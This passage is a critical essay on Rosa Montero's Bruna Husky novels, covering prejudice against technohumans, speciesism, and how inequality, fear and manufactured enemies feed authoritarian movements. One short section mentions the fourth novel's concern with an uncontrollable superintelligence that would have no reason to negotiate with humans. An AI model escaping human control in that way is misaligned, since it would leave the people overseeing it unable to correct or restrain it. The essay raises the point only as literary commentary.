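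Montero does little to make ciborrads sympathetic. During the blackout in the third novel, a gang of about thirty people with extreme modifications comes out of the dark and attacks travellers, carrying chains, iron bars and axes. They glow faintly green and smile because they are enjoying the hunt. Ramón García describes the attackers as ciborrads, although only a couple of them look like ciborrads in the lines he quotes. The narration calls such gangs *alimañas*, "vermin". This language about people with unusual bodies is uncomfortable because it resembles that of a drunk in the first novel, who threatens to exterminate technohumans like rats. The gang is violent, however, whereas Husky was only having a drink when the drunk made his threat.

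### The powerful and the poor

Husky is not much interested in the politics of her own kind. Ramón García attributes to her the complaint that technohumans are "a secondary species and third-class citizens", but the line is probably Chi's, since it comes just before Husky accuses her of victimhood. He writes that Husky thinks the worst discrimination is that of the powerful against the wretched, whether or not the wretched are human.

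In the first novel, a regular at Husky's favourite bar is a human woman who works as a walking advertisement for the energy company Texaco-Repsol. She wears screens on her chest and back that play its slogans at full volume, and she may take them off for only nine hours a day. In exchange she gets a few hundred *gaias*, the local currency, and probably free air. Many people desperately want the job. In a park nearby, a rich child flies about with a toy jet on her back, and an hour of this costs as much as two years of clean air for an adult.

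The two telephone calls in the first chapter also support Husky's view. The Constitution forbids the Samaritans to ask whether a patient is human, but the emergency service may ask whether she is insured. A rich technohuman would have got an ambulance at once, and a poor human would also have had to wait for the Samaritans, though not quite as long.

Technohumans have some troubles that they would not escape by getting rich. Even one with excellent insurance has to serve the manufacturer, cannot visit Labari or Cosmos, and expects to die of the TTT. Husky is right, though, that poverty does more harm to more people.

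### Bears, bugs and other species

Sanz Alonso sees the hatred of technohumans as a form of speciesism, the habit of favouring one's own species simply because it is one's own. She connects it with the way people treat animals, pointing to the insults they use against technohumans. A policeman in the second novel talks of putting technohumans down like mad dogs. Husky herself thinks of well-trained dogs when she sees combat technohumans waiting outside a funeral while their employers mourn inside.

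Sanz Alonso's best example is Melba, a polar bear in a tank in Madrid. The last wild polar bear on record drowned after swimming for hundreds of kilometres without finding ice, while a conservation group followed it in a helicopter. Bioengineers later made Melba from stored genetic material, using the same technique that produces technohumans, because the city wanted a live bear as its emblem. When she dies, they make another. Husky is about the same age as Melba and likes to visit her. Near the end of the first novel, Husky puts her hands against the glass and imagines the two of them floating together. Montero reverses the test in Dick's novel, where androids can be identified by their indifference to animals.

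The argument for technohumans applies only partly to Melba, a bear. A bear can suffer, which gives it a claim not to be hurt. But it probably does not work out each morning how long it has left to live, so the part of the argument based on fear of death is weaker in its case. The law in Montero's world makes a similar distinction. Slaughterhouses must anaesthetise pigs before killing them, but anyone who can afford the very expensive licence may still eat them.

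The argument has no such gap for extraterrestrials. Maio, the flautist, can talk, grieve and make friends, and he saves Husky's life. Technohumans are despised themselves, yet they avoid his people just as humans do, and Husky at first ignores him too.

De Sena, who writes only about the first novel, thinks Montero's remedy is cooperation between species, beginning with how each person treats the others. Husky's odd household is an attractive example, but it is hard to see how friendship would change the Samaritans' priorities or pay for research on the TTT. Technohumans won their rights through a war, a campaign and a treaty. Husky despises political movements, but she relies on those rights when she tells the man on the telephone that his question is unconstitutional.

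### Living bodies and software

De Sena also uses Husky to raise questions about artificial intelligence that can imitate or surpass human thought. This moves too quickly from one kind of artificial being to another. Readers can believe that Husky feels pain because her nerves, blood and brain are like theirs. A computer program might use the same words about pain without having any of these, and the words alone would not show that it felt anything. Perhaps some program could feel, but the novels' case for technohumans does not establish this, because its first premise depends so heavily on their bodies. When Husky shouts in a panic for her flat's computer, "House", to call for help, it fails to recognise her voice, and nobody considers whether the shouting upsets it.

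*Animales difíciles*, the fourth novel in the Husky series, is about intelligence of this other kind, and it is much less friendly. In a summary printed with the first chapter, the publisher warns that people are thoughtlessly developing a superintelligence that they may not be able to control and that could become a brutal weapon. The wording is the publisher's, but Montero's epigraphs suggest a similar concern. Marne notes that she quotes both Bostrom's warning about making something cleverer than oneself and the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, about the best and the worst of times.

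Montero has spent three novels defending artificial people, but she also warns against artificial minds. The two positions are consistent, because whether a being has rights is a separate question from whether it is wise to build it. The makers of technohumans also lost control of them, on Enceladus, and every human there died. That war ended in a treaty because the two sides were fairly evenly matched and each had something to lose. The replicants were few, had only five years to live, and wanted much the same things as their enemies. A superintelligence that did not fear death and needed nothing from humans would have no such reason to negotiate.

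## How fear and hatred feed authoritarian movements in the novel

The groups that cannot make peace in *Los tiempos del odio* all live in the same state. Most of them are human, whereas the replicants of 2062 made peace with the humans who had enslaved them.

### Three camps and four horsemen

Yiannis, the archivist, tells his friends that there are three camps, each more bitter by the day. One supports the democratic order of the United States of the Earth, another follows Jan Lago and wants a right-wing dictatorship, and the third is the terrorists of the EJI (*Ejército de Justicia Instantánea*, or Army of Instant Justice). This speech comes from the third novel, though Ramón García's chapter in Kietrys and colleagues presents it as if it described all three.

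The democrats already govern, so they hardly need to recruit supporters. Their constitution made technohumans the legal equals of humans. But they also let companies sell water and keep the poor behind electrified walls, so they have little to offer people in poverty.

Lago's movement is the most likely place to find the populist anger that the publisher mentions on the jacket of Montero's novel. Yiannis defines Lago's followers only by the kind of government they want, not by hatred of technohumans. Readers of *Lágrimas en la lluvia* will expect Lago to hate technohumans because Hericio of the Human Supremacist Party does.

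The EJI recruits the very young and kills its hostages on live television. Its promise of instant justice, made in its very name, probably appeals to people who are still paying for air a year after the Constitutional Court ruled against its sale. On her way to rescue Lizard, Husky remembers the knives of the "Ins" gouging out eyes and cutting throats. The Ins are almost certainly members of the EJI, since the word looks like a shortened form of *instantánea*. The EJI's quarrel is with the democratic state, and Lizard, the hostage Husky cares about, is human.

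Yiannis compares the camps to the four horsemen of the Apocalypse. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus opens the first four of a scroll's seven seals, releasing riders on a white, a red, a black and a pale horse. Yiannis gives the red horse, War, to Lago. He gives the last horse, Death, to the EJI, and calls it a bay rather than pale. One of his listeners works out that the supporters of democracy must be the black horse, Hunger, since many people on Earth have trouble getting enough to eat.

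This account is fairer than most speeches about extremism because it holds the democrats responsible for one of the calamities, the one that existed before Lago and the EJI became a threat. Yiannis has said that the white horse stands for the victory of the Gospel, but he thinks it might now stand for truth. That reading suits a man who lost his job for exposing false entries in an archive, although truth seems out of place among riders who bring pain.

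He is also unsure whether extremists cause misery or misery produces extremists. At first he says that pain triumphs whenever the horsemen ride, but then he wonders whether what he calls the seals of civility, tolerance and concord break because pain has already triumphed.

### Fear, protection and belonging

Montero leans towards the second version in the first novel. Husky speaks sarcastically of a wonderful democratic system that poisons children who have no money. On the same page, Yiannis warns her that fear makes people hungry for authoritarianism and that everyone around them is frightened. Together, the novels suggest that inequality and insecurity make people afraid, that fearful people want a strong leader, and that leaders then tell them whom to blame.

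The first link is sound but incomplete. People who may not be able to pay for next month's air and water have good reason to be afraid. In these books, people with status are afraid too. Hericio's supporters fear that humans will lose their place at the top. Inequality can frighten both sides, and the poorer side is not obviously the more dangerous.

The second link is weaker. In Montero's history of the future, fear of extraterrestrials drove the nations to merge in 2098, yet the state they formed was a democracy and gave technohumans equal rights that same year. In real history, the Depression of the 1930s helped bring Hitler to power in Germany, but it also helped bring Roosevelt to power in the United States. Frightened people want protection, but they may accept it from a democratic government if they trust one.

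By 2110 nobody in Madrid trusts anybody, and this distrust probably gives Lago his chance. Montero gave one reason why people lose trust in a January 2025 interview with Garcia Higueras. She said transparency is both the strength and the weakness of democracy, because it lets everyone see how hypocritical, dishonest and unequal a democracy can be. A dictatorship has the same faults or worse, but it can hide them.

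Montero's explanation of the EJI differs from Yiannis's. She told Garcia Higueras that she had already written about the manipulation of teenagers in *Los tiempos del odio*. In her view, the vilest powers exploit young people's loneliness and uncertainty about who they are, then use them as weapons. She was thinking of the attack on the Rambla in Barcelona in August 2017, the year before the novel came out. She recalled that some of those responsible were seventeen or eighteen, and that the mother of one of them went to a demonstration against fundamentalism to try to save her other children. In a September interview, El Plural's *Rosa Montero* (2026), she said that violent extremist groups offer an identity "by the easiest route" and console people for the emptiness of existing.

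Fear explains Lago's followers better than it explains the EJI. Someone who wants protection can support Lago and stay at home. A teenager who joins a terrorist group gives up safety, so he or she must be getting something else from it, plausibly a sense of belonging. Ángela, the despised and lonely mathematician of the opening chapter, shows how strong the need to belong can be. She cuts off a piece of her own skin for a man who has barely noticed her, and anyone who wanted to use her would only have to be kind to her first.

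Loneliness cannot be the whole explanation, because most lonely teenagers never hurt anyone, and a recruiter has to find the few who will. Montero puts most of the blame on the recruiters, calling the young attackers cannon fodder and little dolls in other people's hands. Her pity is attractive, but a seventeen-year-old who cuts a hostage's throat also bears some responsibility.

### Manufacturing an enemy

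The last link, in which leaders direct fear at a particular group, is clearest in *Lágrimas en la lluvia*. The conspirators there give the public two kinds of evidence against technohumans. Technohumans commit a series of murders after receiving sabotaged memories, and somebody adds false accusations to the Central Archive, whose official name includes the words "Modifiable Version". When a human who has heard about the murders looks up the history of technohumans, the archive appears to confirm the same story. The conspirators want to provoke violence against technohumans, perhaps even a war, to establish human supremacy.

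Husky and Yiannis discover the plot in different ways. Myriam Chi hires Husky after receiving a video that shows Chi's own murder, and Husky disguises herself as a human to infiltrate the Human Supremacist Party. Yiannis notices the forgeries because he works on the archive. The multinational company that controls the archive is letting them through, knowingly or not.

The murders are real, which makes the public's fear easier to excuse. In the El Plural interview, Montero complains that people have lost their critical capacity and believe what they see and are told. This would be harsh on the humans of 2109, since a critical person would check an archive. Her remarks to Garcia Higueras fit the first novel better. In them, she worries that others can alter or delete real data, leaving no evidence to show what happened.

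The conspirators also exploit a fear of technohumans that many people have had since 2060, when technohumans killed every human on Enceladus. Pardo-Fernández argues that Montero is criticising ideologies that present otherness as a threat. In this novel, the supremacists need a crime as well as an ideology. Technohumans have not committed a suitable crime, so the conspirators arrange one.

A smaller episode in the first novel shows how a general fear can acquire a target. Members of a doomsday sect paint their faces grey and announce that the world will end on 3 February 2109, a date their prophet, a blind physiotherapist, predicted on her deathbed. One human supremacist says that they are cranks but that the world really is ending, "that is, the world we know". The speaker means the world in which humans come first, and so turns the general fear into a fear of technohumans. When the day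 arrives, Husky and Yiannis find the prophecy on a placard lying on the ground and conclude, with some relief, that the world does not seem to be ending.

### Whom people hate in 2110

Technohumans are less central to the hatred in the third novel. The Human Supremacist Party exists because of them, whereas Lago's followers and the EJI are fighting over who should govern the Earth. The most urgent outside threat comes from Cosmos, a human state. The armed gang on the road attacks anyone travelling, and the character everyone despises at the start is a human woman with an unusual face.

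Ramón García writes that the reps are caught in the middle of the three camps. They would probably suffer under either kind of dictatorship, but his examples of discrimination against them come from the first two novels. He is more convincing when he lists technohumans alongside poor humans, ciborrads and extraterrestrials as the outcasts of this world. He also quotes the philosopher Val Plumwood, who says that new "others" can inflame fanatics who define themselves by their hostility to someone else. Chung-Ying Yang's chapter in the same volume, on the second and third novels, has the broader word "otherness" in its title, which suits the third novel better.

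Blame is therefore much more scattered in 2110 than in 2109. Lago and the EJI bring a democracy close to civil war without agreeing on a scapegoat. Having a group to blame evidently helps an authoritarian movement, but the movement may not need a particular group if everyone already distrusts everyone else.

### A day without electricity

Late in *Los tiempos del odio*, the coup and the blackout paralyse Madrid. Husky and two other women drive out of the city between abandoned vehicles, which Husky sees as mechanical corpses. Floods have torn the dead from old graves and left them hanging in the trees. There the women meet an armed gang that hunts travellers. The power has been off for little more than twenty-four hours, and the narrator comments that the collapse of society has already brought out savage bands.

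Montero told Garcia Higueras that the Husky novels are the most realistic books she has written, and that their world is no worse than ours. It therefore seems fair to compare the novel's blackout with real ones. On 28 April 2025, almost all of Spain lost power. People in Madrid directed traffic, gathered around battery radios and walked home, and the city remained largely calm. New York was also mostly peaceful during the blackout of 1965. But when the city lost power for about twenty-five hours in July 1977, looters emptied shops in many poor districts and the police arrested more than 3,000 people.

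A power cut alone evidently does not turn people into savages. New York in 1977 had high unemployment and a government that had nearly gone bankrupt, and Montero's Madrid is in a worse state, with a coup in progress. The comparison therefore gives some support to the idea that poverty and insecurity make disorder more likely. It does less to make the gang plausible, because the looters of 1977 mostly wanted goods, whereas the gang hunts for pleasure. The gang must also have existed before the blackout, since its thirty members already had extreme bodily modifications and a collection of weapons, but now nobody was left to stop them.

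The scene also shows why people might want a dictator. After meeting that gang, many travellers would accept soldiers on every corner without asking who sent them. If the people behind a coup also cause the blackout, they can offer protection from a danger they created. The disorder would then be a means of gaining power, as the murders are in the first novel.

### A plot from the sixteenth century

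Husky uncovers a hidden network of power behind all this that goes back to the sixteenth century. This fits badly with the social explanation. If the network has been operating for more than five hundred years, it was operating in 2098, when the Earth became a democracy and technohumans gained their rights, so it cannot by itself explain why things are getting worse. Poverty, distrust and the price of water are better explanations because they can change from year to year.

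The third novel also poses a political difficulty because it asks readers to believe that a secret group runs the world, a claim authoritarian movements have often made. The best-known example is the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that the Nazis used against the Jews. Montero herself attacks this way of thinking in the first novel, where conspirators forge records to incriminate a minority. However, her secret group in the third novel consists of the powerful and not of a despised minority.

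The most sympathetic reading is that the network stands for wealth that has stayed in few hands for centuries. The sixteenth century is a sensible starting point, because in 1545 the Spanish empire began to take silver from Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, and it later forced indigenous people to work in the mines. In Montero's future, Potosí is the name of a distant mining planet that the Earth exploits together with Labari and Cosmos. On this reading, the network profits from the conditions that create the anger of 2110 but does not create that anger itself.

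The 737 chief executives Montero mentioned at the novel's launch in 2018 show how easily an explanation based on economic structures turns into one that blames individuals. The number probably comes from a 2011 study of corporate ownership by Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston, who calculated that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the value of the world's multinational companies. Those shareholders include banks and funds, and they can hold this control without meeting or plotting. Montero's version replaces them with chief executives, who are easier to blame and much easier to portray in a thriller.

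Reviewers seem to have enjoyed Montero's conspiracies. The reviews that Seix Barral quotes on the jacket of the third novel cover the series as it then stood and, as expected on a jacket, are all favourable. Miguel Ferrary of *La Opinión de Málaga* praises a conspiracy that catches the reader like a spider's web, and Miguel Mena of *Heraldo de Aragón* finds traces of Orwell and Dickens, along with a warning and a portrait of society. Cuadra, the harshest critic of the third novel, objects to Husky's sacrifice for Lizard, not to the novel's politics. But the conspiracy plot conflicts with the portrait of society, because a detective story needs a culprit and Husky cannot solve a social problem such as the price of water by arresting someone.

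### Montero on democracy

At the same launch, Montero said that the world had reached a critical point from which it might slide into "involution". Spaniards used the word *involución* for the return to dictatorship that many of them feared after Franco's death in 1975, when Montero was in her twenties. In February 1981, armed Civil Guards stormed the parliament in Madrid in a failed coup. The coup in *Los tiempos del odio* takes place at about the same time of year, in late February or early March. Montero may have intended the parallel, and older Spanish readers would probably notice it.

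In 2025 Montero still preferred the worst democracy to the best dictatorship, but she sounded more alarmed. She told Garcia Higueras that democracy was in free fall everywhere and had lost much of its credibility and legitimacy. When Garcia Higueras mentioned Trump's return to power and asked about Spain, Montero replied that the same thing was happening there and all over the world. She called Elon Musk's interview with the leader of the German far right frightening, and said that societies sometimes choose to commit suicide out of ignorance.

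The comparison of democracy with dictatorship is convincing within the novels because the alternatives are Labari, which has slave markets, and totalitarian Cosmos. It is less likely to persuade someone in zone 0, who may never have seen either and who compares democracy with what it promised. Ignorance does not explain that person's anger well. Montero partly recognises this when she calls for people to renew and reinvent democracy as well as defend it. In the novels, the government could begin by enforcing the ruling that nobody may sell air.
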